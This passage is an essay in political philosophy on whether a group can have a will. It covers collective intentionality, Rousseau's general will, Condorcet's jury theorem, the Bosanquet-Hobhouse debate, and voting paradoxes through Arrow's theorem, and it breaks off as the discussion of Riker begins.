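# Whether a Group Can Have a Will of Its Own

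## What it would mean for a group to have a will

People describe groups in the language they use for persons. They say that a jury thinks the defendant guilty, a company wants a larger share of the market, or a people wills its independence. Philosophers discuss such statements under the heading of collective intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines as the power of minds to direct themselves jointly at such things as facts, goals and values. ("Intentionality" here covers beliefs and emotions as well as intentions.) They disagree about what makes the statements true, if anything does. It may be something about each member individually, or a relation between the members, or the group may be an agent in its own right. The answer matters outside philosophy too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out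 that a law everyone made together has a different standing from one that a single ruler imposed.

John Searle, the American philosopher who gave the debate its present name in 1990, asked his readers to picture people sitting on the grass in various parts of a park. It suddenly starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each person has the intention "I am running to the shelter", which doesn't depend on what anyone else intends or does. In Searle's second version, the people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography calls for the whole company to converge on the shelter. The dancers may make exactly the same movements as the first group, so that a passer-by could not tell the scenes apart, but only the dancers are doing something together.

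The movements are the same in both scenes, so Searle placed the difference in the intentions. A dancer in the second scene intends to run to the shelter, as each person in the first does, but she intends it because "we" are performing this part of the piece. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, draws the same conclusion because everything else in the two scenes is constant.

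Some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe do not accept this step, because they understand intention through the action under way and would not look for an inner state. Others object that people seem to do some things jointly without anyone intending them, as when many people damage the environment while each pursues his own projects. The pollution case is a weak objection when the question is whether a group has a will, since nobody would say that the polluters willed the damage.

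Ordinary sentences don't show the difference between the scenes. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps in different towns on different days, or that we sang it together. Ludwig calls these the distributive and collective readings. If the collective reading is true, so is the distributive one, but the reverse does not hold. A survey that asks people one at a time what they want can therefore establish that "we" want something in the distributive sense without settling whether "we" want it in the collective sense.

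### Preference, intention and will

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) describes a university dean who asks what the seventeen members of the philosophy department intend to do about a vacancy. Each member may have a preference, which is a ranking of one option above another, such as a logician above a historian. But no single member is in a position to form the intention the dean is asking about, such as an intention that the post go to a logician, because filling the post is up to the department.

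An intention, unlike a preference, settles a question. As Velleman explains, it both causes the matter to turn out one way rather than another and represents the matter, in the mind of the person who has it, as closed. Even a very strong preference may do neither. Someone who has formed an intention stops asking whether to do something and starts asking how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher of action Michael Bratman with the point that intention involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire. On a rival view, which Bratman calls the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*, intentions reduce to certain desires and beliefs, which makes the line between wanting and intending much harder to draw.

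Intentions have to be consistent with one another in a way that goals do not, as an example from Bratman shows. A scholar applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she cannot have both. She can rationally aim at both and let the institutions decide, but she cannot rationally plan to take up both. Velleman's explanation is that having a goal settles nothing, so incompatible goals can coexist as long as the matter stays open, whereas nobody can settle a matter in two incompatible ways. Preferences are like goals in this respect.

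A will, in the sense that matters for groups, is a capacity to form intentions and act on them, so it must be able to settle what is done. A group that can only rank options always needs somebody else to choose for it. Suppose the seventeen philosophers give the dean their seventeen rankings and do nothing more. The vacancy is still open, and if the dean then picks a candidate, even the one most of them prefer, she is making the decision herself, using information from the department.

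However, settling a matter seems like something only one party can do. Suppose two people want to lift a heavy sofa. Each alone can settle only whether he lifts his own end, not whether the sofa leaves the floor. To decide that it will, he would also have to decide the other's part, leaving him no discretion. Velleman thought this was the real puzzle about sharing an intention, harder than the question of how two minds could share a mental state. He conceded in a footnote that Bratman had answered one form of it by making each person's intention depend on the other's.

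### Common knowledge

People who act together also need to know certain things about one another, which the theories describe using the notion of common knowledge. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy both expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. If each has learned of the other's plan from a friend, the plan is mutual knowledge, because both know it. But Ken may still think Maggy doesn't know that he knows, and he may wonder whether she will come. If they instead agree on the meeting face to face, the plan is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how an open statement can turn mutual knowledge into common knowledge. Every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, each perhaps thinking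 that only she knows, until one of them announces it.

Nobody carries an endless list of such thoughts in his head. Even four levels come to 30 propositions for two people, and to more than 11,000 for a party of ten. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of the notion in *Convention* (1969), replaced the list with a public basis, in this case the spoken agreement. Ken and Maggy both know that they made the agreement; the fact that they made it indicates to each of them that both know this; and it also indicates to each of them that they will meet at noon. From these three conditions, either person can work out as many of the levels as needed.

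A story from computer science, which List retells in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, shows how much the higher levels can matter. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends his plan but cannot know that it arrived. The second sends back a confirmation but cannot know that it arrived either. Every message leaves its sender in doubt, so no number of messages produces common knowledge. Generals who insist on certainty therefore never act together, even though both want to attack and know a good deal about each other's wishes. Real groups usually manage with less than certainty, and later theorists have defined weaker, approximate forms of common knowledge for them.

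The picnickers in the park already have common knowledge, so that can't be what they lack. They can all see one another running, and each can see that the others see it, but they are still people who happen to be heading the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of two tourists. You and I may each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and this may be common knowledge between us, without our intending to visit it together.

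### The central problem

Two attractive claims conflict. The first is that a collective intention is more than a sum of individual intentions. The examples of the park and the Taj Mahal support it, and Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), calls collective intentional behaviour a primitive phenomenon that cannot be analysed into individual behaviour. The second is that every intention belongs to some individual. Intentions are states of minds, minds depend on brains, and a dance company has no brain apart from those of the dancers. Another argument for this claim is that only my own intention seems able to commit me to a course of action, while yours gives me a reason only through what I believe or want. But if every intention in the park belongs to some dancer, then a complete list of what each dancer intends leaves out nothing, and it is hard to see where the collective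 intention could be.

Older writers tended to give up one claim or the other. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, explained social facts by a collective consciousness, which on the usual reading can bypass the individual's own psychology. Max Weber gave the decisive role to the attitudes of individuals, who act on what they expect of one another. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the generation before Searle, tried to keep both claims by introducing the we-intention, which has the form "we will do this" but exists in an individual. (Rousseau's general will, the will of a people directed at its common good, is an earlier ancestor.) Most people who work on the subject today follow Sellars in accepting some version of both claims and trying to reconcile them.

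One proposal is that the company of dancers is a further subject with an intention of its own. Grammar encourages this view, since "I intend to sing" has a subject who does the intending, and "we intend to sing" seems to need one too. Ludwig resists the inference and argues that sentences about what "we" do can be true of several individual agents without any additional plural agent. A different worry is that the company's intention would not explain how each dancer is committed to the dance, because a member of a group can be indifferent to the group's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on shared agency gives the example of a physics graduate student during the space race. The United States pays for her research in order to beat the Soviet Union, and she is part of the United States, but unlike the dancers she has no commitment to the shared goal and cares only about her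 career and her mortgage.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

People can mean different things when they talk about what a group wants, and some of the trouble comes from treating these as one. List, a political philosopher, distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude, which require very different things of the group's members.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes produced by an aggregation rule, such as majority vote or averaging. For example, "The current generation of teenagers likes Facebook" describes an aggregate attitude. It requires only that the teenagers have attitudes that can be counted. They need not know of one another or have anything in common except when they were born. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the summative account, on which every attitude attributed to a group is an aggregate attitude, so a class is determined to resist a law if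 and only if all or most of its members are. An aggregate attitude depends on the rule used to produce it and may be inconsistent. It also does not guide anyone's action by itself. An election settles who governs only because there is an institution in which people treat the count as decisive.

A common attitude requires more. Every member must hold it, and the members must have common awareness that they all do. The belief that a banknote has value is an example. The note keeps its value because people accept it, and they accept it because they expect others to. Such attitudes sustain much of social life, and false beliefs that others hold them can do the same. If each citizen privately detests a regime but believes that all the others support it, the regime may last as though it had real support, and it may fall quickly once a few people speak out publicly.

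A corporate attitude is one that a group holds as an agent in its own right. List's examples include courts, companies and states. The group must be organised so that it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency, which rules out a stampede or the crowd that happens to be in Times Square. The members have to contribute to this, but they need not share the resulting attitude or even be aware of it. A state, for example, can act through its intelligence services on judgments about matters most of its citizens have never thought about.

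Of the three, only the corporate attitude by definition governs what the group does, so it is the closest to a will that makes decisions. It also gives the weakest guarantee that the members want what the group wants. The student in the space race is a typical case, and a citizen who hears that "the country has decided" may have had no more part in the decision than she did.

The dancers do not fit easily into this scheme. They share far more than a statistic, yet a single performance hardly makes them an organisation like a court. List would presumably describe them by their common attitudes, since he doubts that social science needs a special category of we-attitudes and thinks that positing a new plural subject for every joint action would give us too many subjects. But the running picnickers can have common attitudes too, since they all want to get dry and everyone can see that they do.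 The description therefore works only if the dancers' common intentions differ from the picnickers' in some further respect.

### Content, mode and subject

That further respect could lie in any of three places, because an intention has a content (what it is about), a mode (what makes it an intention and not, say, a fear) and a subject (whoever has it). If the collective element is in the content, each of the two tourists intends *that they visit the Taj Mahal together*, but does so in the ordinary individual way. Bratman builds his theory on intentions like these. If it is in the mode, each tourist intends the visit in a special way, as one of "us", and would express this by saying "we intend" even though the state is in one head. Sellars took this line, and so do Searle and the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela. If it is in the subject, the two tourists have to form a unit, and the unit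 has the intention. Gilbert is the best-known defender of a view of this last kind. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she holds that people share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". By this she means that the subject of the intention is the two people, bound by a commitment that they made together and that neither can cancel alone, and not that the body has a consciousness of its own.

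## Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher from Geneva, believed that a whole people could have a will, and he used this idea to explain how people could live under laws and still be free. People who live together need laws, but whoever obeys a law seems to be obeying the person who made it. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau (1762) therefore looked for an association in which each member unites with all the others, yet obeys only himself and remains "as free as before". He proposed that citizens should be subject only to the general will. If the general will is also each citizen's own will, a citizen who obeys it is obeying himself.

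### The general will and the will of all

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all. The will of all is the sum of what the citizens want for themselves, which makes it an aggregate attitude. The general will concerns only the common interest. Rousseau wrote that the general will is what remains of the private wills after taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

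Rousseau gave no worked example, but a small one shows what he may have had in mind. Three citizens want a bridge that costs 90 and must share the cost. Anna proposes that she pay 20 and the other two pay 35 each. Bruno and Clara each propose the same split in their own favour. The average of the three proposals is 30 each, so the private advantages cancel and leave an equal division of the cost.

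Suppose that Anna and Bruno form a faction and agree to propose 25 for each of themselves and 40 for Clara. Averaging the proposals no longer gives equal shares, since Clara pays more than 33 and the others a little over 28 each. If the three take a majority vote instead, the faction gets its whole proposal. Rousseau feared this outcome most. When one association outweighs all the rest, he wrote, the result is "a single difference" and there is no longer a general will. He wanted no factions in the state or, failing that, as many as possible and of equal size.

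The arithmetic in the example works only because the three biases are symmetrical. If Anna and Bruno both lived far from the bridge, each might propose a discount for distant households without having met the other, and Clara would lose just as she does to the faction.

Rousseau also claimed that if the citizens were well informed and "had no communication one with another", their decision would always be good. The political theorist Michael Walzer took him to mean that there should be no meetings and no persuasion. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) debates the sentence at length. David Estlund points out that it describes conditions under which the people would never go wrong, but does not make silence necessary for finding the general will. Jeremy Waldron notes that the next sentence contrasts this silence with intrigue and faction, not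 with debate. In the later *Letters from the Mountain*, Rousseau has citizens state their views and give reasons before they vote. But *The Social Contract* also treats long debates as a sign of a state in decline, so his view is far from that of Jürgen Habermas, who thinks public discussion should form the common will.

### Three readings

Interpreters disagree about what the general will is. Many identify it with a common interest that exists before anyone votes. David Lay Williams, for example, takes the general will to be the citizens' willing of an objective common good. On this reading, the general will is always right, as Rousseau says, because a law against the common interest would not express it. But it is harder to see why the citizens have to vote, since a wise and honest ruler could serve their common interest without asking them. Yet Rousseau held that any law the people had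 not ratified in person was void, and that the English were free only while electing Parliament.

On another reading, the general will is what citizens will when they ask themselves the right question. Rousseau says that when someone proposes a law, the assembly must consider whether it conforms to the general will, not whether each member approves of it. A man who sells his vote answers a different question, namely whether the proposal is good for him or his paymaster. Rousseau adds that the man evades the general will in himself but does not extinguish it. This passage fits well with Joshua Cohen's view that citizens with a general will share a conception of their common good, know that they share it, and can act on reasons drawn from it. But it isn't clear why all of them must take part in making the laws if a few who asked the right question would reach the same answer.

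A third group of interpreters defines the general will as the outcome of a fair procedure. Gopal Sreenivasan collects four conditions from different chapters of the book: the subject is perfectly general, the decision applies equally to all citizens, everyone takes part, and everyone thinks for himself. If the result of such a vote is the general will, a citizen in the minority was wrong about what the general will was, as Rousseau says. But Rousseau adds that this presupposes a majority which still has "the characteristics of the general will". Sreenivasan admits that a vote can meet all four conditions and still fail to serve the common good.

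Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, argues that a will must include both an aim and a way of deciding how to pursue it. If one partner in a couple replaces the television without telling the other, acting on their shared view of what is good for them both, the purchase may be in their common interest, but they did not decide on it together. A procedure with no aim, such as a coin toss, is not a will either. Hatch concludes that the general will is a capacity that citizens have jointly, as the judges of a supreme court jointly have the power to decide cases. This seems the best of the readings because it distinguishes wanting something from deciding on it. Citizens may all recognise that a bridge is in their common interest and still not have decided whether to build it.

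### Condorcet's jury theorem

Rousseau's confidence that a majority can identify the common interest still needs explaining. In the best-known explanation, *Rousseau's General Will* (1988), Grofman and Feld attribute three beliefs to him: there is a common good, citizens are sometimes wrong about it, and the assembly's vote is the most reliable way of finding it when citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly. They call this an epistemic reading because it treats a vote as a judgment about a fact rather than the expression of a preference.

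The mathematics comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes an odd number of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

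With three voters at *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, where the 3 counts the ways of choosing the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.733 with nine voters and about 0.98 with 101. Even at *p* = 0.51, it reaches 0.98 with about 10,000 voters, though it is only 0.58 with 101.

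The theorem helps make sense of Rousseau's strange remark that a citizen in the minority was simply mistaken. Suppose again that each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and that neither answer was more likely at the outset. Then each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds in favour of the majority by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After a vote of 60 to 41, the odds are more than 2,000 to 1, and a sensible member of the minority should change his mind. After a vote of 51 to 50, they are only 3 to 2, so the majority is no more reliable than a single voter picked at random. This result fits Rousseau's view that graver questions need larger majorities, though the theorem never yields the certainty he claimed.

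### Whether the theorem applies to politics

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, that voters are better than chance at finding it, and that their votes are independent. Each of these assumptions can fail in politics.

The assumption of a correct answer causes the most trouble for Rousseau. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) rejects the epistemic reading because, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion makes something the general will and isn't merely strong evidence of it. If so, voters have nothing independent of the vote to be right about. This objection seems too strong, given Rousseau's proviso about the characteristics of the majority. Estlund also objects that the common interest must depend somehow on the interests of individuals, which may have nothing in common. Then there would be no correct answer even if every citizen sincerely looked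 for one. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld accept that the public interest doesn't exist on every question. They restrict it mainly to general rules and suppose that citizens already share some basic values.

The theorem in this form also requires exactly two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The political scientist William Riker used this to argue against the idea of a popular will.

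Waldron concentrates on competence. If voters are right less than half the time, a larger assembly is less likely to choose correctly. At 40 per cent accuracy, a majority of 101 voters is right with a probability of only about 0.02. Condorcet explained that people can do worse than a coin toss when they share a prejudice. He also thought that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, so adding members, which should make a majority more reliable, may also lower their average accuracy. Rousseau also doubted the people's judgment. He called them a "blind multitude" that often does not know what it wills, and he brought in a lawgiver of almost superhuman wisdom to guide them.

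As a remedy, Condorcet proposed that an unenlightened people vote directly only on its security, liberty and property, where personal interest is enough to inform everyone, and otherwise elect people wiser than itself. Rousseau refused to allow representatives, but he restricted the people to general laws and left particular cases to the government. Waldron prefers discussion among the citizens, through which those who understand a question can persuade the others.

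Waldron argues that discussion need not violate the theorem's assumption of independence. The theorem concerns how accurate people are when they vote, regardless of how they became so. If I change my mind because your argument is good, I can still vote on my own judgment. Independence fails when I vote for something *because* you are voting for it. Grofman and Feld accepted this distinction in their reply, but warned that there was little evidence that discussion made groups more accurate than the statistical effect alone would.

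The distinction doesn't remove every worry about common influences. Suppose 101 citizens all follow the same newspaper, which is right on 60 per cent of questions. Each is 60 per cent accurate, and so is the majority, because they are all right or all wrong together. Adding a million readers would not help. For a larger group to be more accurate, its members need sources that make different mistakes.

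Factions have a similar effect. Estlund had wondered whether internally democratic factions might make the whole group more accurate. If all voters are equally accurate and better than chance, a faction that decides by majority vote is more reliable than any one of its members, but Grofman and Feld showed that this gain cannot make up for the loss of independent votes. Nine voters who each have a 0.6 probability of being right reach the right majority decision with probability 0.733 if they vote separately. If they form three blocs of three, each voting as its own majority decides, the probability falls to about 0.716. If five of the nine form a bloc that always outvotes the rest, it is 0.683. In the worst case, where a small clique controls a larger one and so on up to the whole assembly, the group is no more accurate than a single average member.

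The result changes when some voters are much better judges than others. If three people are right 90 per cent of the time and six are right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority of the nine is right 91 per cent of the time. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right raises this to 97 per cent. The six weaker judges can then overrule a two-to-one verdict of the experts only if they are unanimous.

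The loss from the three equal blocs is less than two percentage points, which hardly justifies Rousseau's alarm about factions. Estlund explains that alarm better. Members of a faction ask what is good for the faction, so their votes are no longer answers to the question before the assembly. In the bridge example, Anna and Bruno have stopped asking what would be fair to Clara, rather than misjudging it.

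The epistemic reading explains why an assembly of informed citizens, honestly trying to identify a common interest that exists, would usually succeed, but it doesn't explain why the result is a *will*. If the vote only measures something that already exists, it resembles a thermometer reading, and one could hope to get the same information by other means, a hope that some of Rousseau's successors took seriously.

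### Bosanquet's "real will" and Hobhouse's reply

Bernard Bosanquet, a British philosopher influenced by Hegel, distinguished a person's actual will from his real will. The actual will is what he wants at a given moment, and it often conflicts with what he wants at other times. To find the real will, one would have to correct each want in light of all the others and reconcile the result with what other people want. Bosanquet admitted that the person might not recognise his will after so much correction, but still regarded it as what he really wanted and identified it with the general will.

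Bosanquet's example was Themistocles asking the Athenian assembly to spend the revenue of the silver mines on a fleet instead of sharing it among the citizens. If every citizen had preferred his share of the money, the will of all would have been unanimous, but the general will would still have been for the fleet that later defeated the Persians at Salamis. Bosanquet thought Rousseau had betrayed his own insight by looking for the general will in the votes of isolated individuals. He himself looked for it in the laws and institutions that a people builds up over generations.

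The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse, Bosanquet's chief critic, had much in common with him. Grygieńć records in *Bernard Bosanquet a Leonard Hobhouse* that both took the philosopher T. H. Green as a model and worked to improve the condition of the poor. But in 1917 Hobhouse was reading Hegel in a London garden when German aircraft bombed the city, and he believed the bombing was the outcome of the doctrine he was reading. That claim blames too much on a theory of the will, but Hobhouse's arguments in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918) do not depend on it.

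Hobhouse's first point is that a foolish or short-sighted choice is as real as any other. Perhaps I would choose differently if I saw all the consequences, but that would be another choice. Hobhouse imagines a man called John Jones, who is told about the harmonious life that he supposedly wills. Jones rejects it because it leaves no room for his passions, his appetites and his desire to get the better of other people. If someone tells him that these desires contradict one another, he replies, "Consistency be hanged!" Perhaps Jones could come to will the harmonious life, but he would have to change first, and that will is not his at present. Hobhouse therefore proposes to call it the ideal will or simply the good will.

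Hobhouse also denies that such wills would add up to one will. If everyone became perfectly rational, their wills might be exactly alike, but they would still be separate. Two people who smell the same rose each have their own experience of the smell, and a father whose child has a toothache feels pity, not toothache. Hobhouse thinks this separateness matters most when one person coerces another, because the one who imposes the penalty doesn't feel it and may not understand the desire it suppresses. Where those who govern are largely exempt from the penalties they impose, he thinks, their power is open to great abuse, and a theory on which ruler and subject have one will hides that danger.

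A defender of Bosanquet might answer that people sometimes look back and say, "I never really wanted that." But they say it about themselves and after the event, and someone who says it for them beforehand lacks that authority. As *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State* reports, critics also complained that Bosanquet's reliance on existing institutions leaves no standard by which to judge the state, and G. D. H. Cole, who translated Rousseau, saw in it a glorification of the status quo.

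### "Forced to be free"

Hobhouse saw that the doctrine could justify unlimited coercion in the name of a man's real will. If a way of life expresses that will, forcing him to live that way does not interfere with his will. Since nobody can observe the real will, not even the man himself, whoever has power can claim to know it. Rousseau has faced the same charge because he wrote, in a notorious sentence of *The Social Contract*, that the community will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this means he will be "forced to be free".

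Rousseau gave the general will a much narrower scope than a complete way of life. It makes only general laws that apply to every citizen alike, and a private sphere remains in which neither the law nor other people interfere. He also rejected the maxim that a government may sacrifice one innocent person for the good of the many, calling it one of the most despicable that tyranny had ever invented.

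Compulsion is also less paradoxical when the people subject to it have decided on it. Each of three citizens who want a bridge would be best off if the other two paid for it. But if all three refuse to pay, there will be no bridge, and each will be worse off than if all had paid. All three can therefore vote for a compulsory charge. If Anna later changes her mind about paying, the collector is enforcing a decision she took part in, and she doesn't need a hidden self to recognise it as hers.

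It is harder to answer on behalf of a citizen who voted against the law. Hatch suggests that such a citizen can regard his vote as an opinion about the common good, offered to a body that has not yet decided. He wills that the citizens decide together, so he gets what he wills even when his opinion loses. Musicians do something similar when they adjust their tempo to one another, because each wants the performance to belong to all of them. This is the best answer available to Rousseau. Unlike Bosanquet's theory, it doesn't let anyone declare the citizens' will without asking them.

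Rousseau's answer is demanding, however, because many people vote to get their way and feel they have lost when they are outvoted. Rousseau knew this, and he wrote that the founder of a people must be ready to change human nature, turning each individual from a complete whole into part of a larger one. John Jones would have to change in this way before the general will could be his. The answer also depends on Rousseau's condition that the majority still has the characteristics of the general will, since without them there is no freedom "regardless of which side one takes". He did not say who should judge whether that condition holds. If the minority believes that the majority has voted for its private interest, and the majority believes that the minority has made a mistake, another vote will not settle which of them is right.

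## The will of a group as a sum of preferences

Rousseau asked citizens to set aside their private interests and judge what is good for all of them. Quinton's summative account, which he defended in "Social Objects" (1975), takes people's attitudes as they are and attributes to a group whatever all or most of its members believe or want.

The account is appealing because it needs only individuals and their attitudes, not group minds. Quinton thought that groups depend on individuals at least as much as individuals depend on groups. His account also allows everyday statements about groups, such as "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates should stay low", to be true. He called these statements metaphorical, but he gave each one a condition under which it is true, and a survey of the members can establish whether the condition holds. Someone who cannot believe in group minds might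 instead call the statements useful fictions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, we hold organisations responsible for what they do intentionally, and we predict their behaviour from what they believe and want. Both practices would be hard to understand if all such statements were false.

### Gilbert's counterexamples

In *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987), Gilbert argues that the summative account does not fit what people mean when they attribute beliefs to groups, and adds that group preference is a similar phenomenon. Suppose that every member of a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react. The summative account implies that the department believes this too, but few people would say that it does. If a visitor asked a member what the department thought, the member could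 honestly answer that she had no idea.

A defender of the account can reply by adding a common knowledge condition. On this complex summative account, a group believes something if and only if most of its members believe it and this is common knowledge among them. The silent department fails the second condition, so it has no belief about eating meat.

Gilbert answers this reply with an example in which a company appoints the same people to two committees, one to write a dress code and the other to assess its new telephones. The members all think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. It seems right to say that the dress code committee believes this and wrong to say that the telephone committee does. But the members and their beliefs are the same in both cases, so on the complex account either both committees believe it or neither does.

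Shokri's *Group Belief* gives a similar example, in which one panel of experts serves as both the modern and the classical art jury in a competition. The panel may give a painting a prize in one capacity and reject it in the other. Shokri proposes that a group's members must share a belief of the form "given the considerations that matter to this group, *p*". Each juror can consistently believe that the painting deserves a prize by modern standards but not by classical ones. Likewise, the telephone committee has no view about spandex because clothing has no bearing on its task. This repair seems to work, but it departs somewhat from Quinton's view, since whoever adds up the beliefs must first know what the group is for.

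Gilbert also thinks that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. In Shokri's version of the argument, ten friends discuss where to go camping. Everyone's first choice is unacceptable to the others, so they settle on Banff, although none of them thinks it is the best place. Gilbert would allow that the group believes Banff is best. Shokri objects that the friends have only agreed to act as if Banff were best. Two chess players who need a second white queen may agree to use a captured black one without believing that it is white.

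The objection has some force against Gilbert's account of belief, because people who believe something take it to be true, but it has much less against an account of a group's will. The friends have settled where they are going, as people do when they form an intention, and adding up their favourite places would not have produced that result. A defender of Quinton can point out that all ten now intend to go to Banff, but only because they have already made the decision in some other way, and the sum of their intentions merely reflects it.

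### One set of preferences, three winners

When members disagree, what "all or most" of them want defines what the group wants only if one view has a majority. With two options and no tie, one option always has a majority. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about choices between two options. May showed that majority voting is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, gives every vote the same weight, treats the two options alike, and responds to a changed vote in the right direction, so that one changed vote breaks a tie.

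Adding up preferences becomes difficult when there are more than two options. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules. For example, suppose that four of nine voters rank A over B over C, three rank C over B over A, and two rank B over C over A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Runoff | C 5, A 4 | C |
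| Pairwise majority | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |
| Borda count | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. A runoff eliminates B, which has the fewest first places, and the two voters who put B first then support C. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. An option that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, which here is B. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each voter's first choice two points, the second one point and the last none.

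All four rules count every voter equally and start from the same nine rankings. A has the most first-place votes, but five of the nine voters rank it last. B is the first choice of only two voters, but nobody ranks it last. Saying that the group wants A accurately describes the first choices, while saying that it wants B accurately describes the comparisons. The summative account does not determine which claim is right about the group.

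### Cycles

It might seem natural to settle the matter in favour of pairwise majority voting, since it extends May's rule to several options. But Condorcet discovered that it can fail to produce any winner. Suppose that three voters have these rankings:

1. A over B over C
2. B over C over A
3. C over A over B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. By majority, the group therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A voter deciding alone could choose her favourite, but whichever option the group chose, a majority would prefer another. The Borda count doesn't help here either, since it gives all three options the same score.

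Taking the votes in sequence produces a winner, but which option wins depends on the order. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B. Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins, so a chairman who knows the rankings and sets the order can obtain any result he likes.

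### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Earlier writers had examined voting rules one at a time, but Arrow started from conditions that a good rule might have to satisfy and asked which rules satisfy all of them. The rules he considered take each person's ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and derive a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states five conditions.

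*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work whatever rankings people have. With three options there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 2,197 combinations, and the rule must give a result for each. *Social ordering* requires that result to be a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle. Together, these two conditions rule out pairwise majority voting. *Weak Pareto* requires that if everybody prefers A to B, so does the group. *Non-dictatorship* requires that there be no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.

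The remaining condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates it. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, D in that order and two others rank B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. She may do this dishonestly, to help A, and Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was intended for honest people.

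Arrow's theorem states that, with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. A standard proof uses the three-voter cycle. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. Any decisive set with more than one member can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks A over B over C, the second part ranks B over C over A, and everyone outside the set ranks C over A over B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group must too.

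The group also has to compare A with C. If it prefers A, the first part has prevailed against everyone else. If it does not, then B is above C and C is at least level with A, so B must be above A, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else. Arrow's conditions imply that a set which prevails in this way on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. There is therefore always a smaller decisive set, and repeating the step eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator. (List and Pettit later proved a related theorem about combining judgments.)

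Critics have questioned several of the conditions. James Buchanan objected to social ordering because it transfers to a group a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. This objection comes naturally to defenders of the summative account, who think the group is not an agent and so have no reason to expect it to be consistent. Arrow replied that without consistency the result depends on the path the group takes to reach it, as in the three-voter example. Relaxing the condition slightly, so that only strict preferences have to be consistent, does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the only additional rules this allows give some set of people joint control and give each of them a veto.

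Independence is more controversial. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore where voters placed Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie accepts that preferences about Abraham Lincoln would be irrelevant to that election, but points out that Nader was on the ballot. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) adds that almost all participants in experiments on social choice reject the condition. However, rules that violate it tend to reward voters who misreport their preferences.

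The economist Ian Little raised a different objection. Independence compares the group's ranking under people's actual preferences with the ranking it would have if their preferences were different. Little saw no reason to require the two rankings to correspond, because if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order". This objection is plausible if the question is what a people wills today. But it doesn't apply to the nine-voter example, where the result depends on the rule even though the voters' preferences stay the same.

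### Riker's argument

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker used these results to make a general argument that voting cannot reveal the will of the people. He used "populism" to mean the view that voting reveals this will and that the government ought to carry it out.

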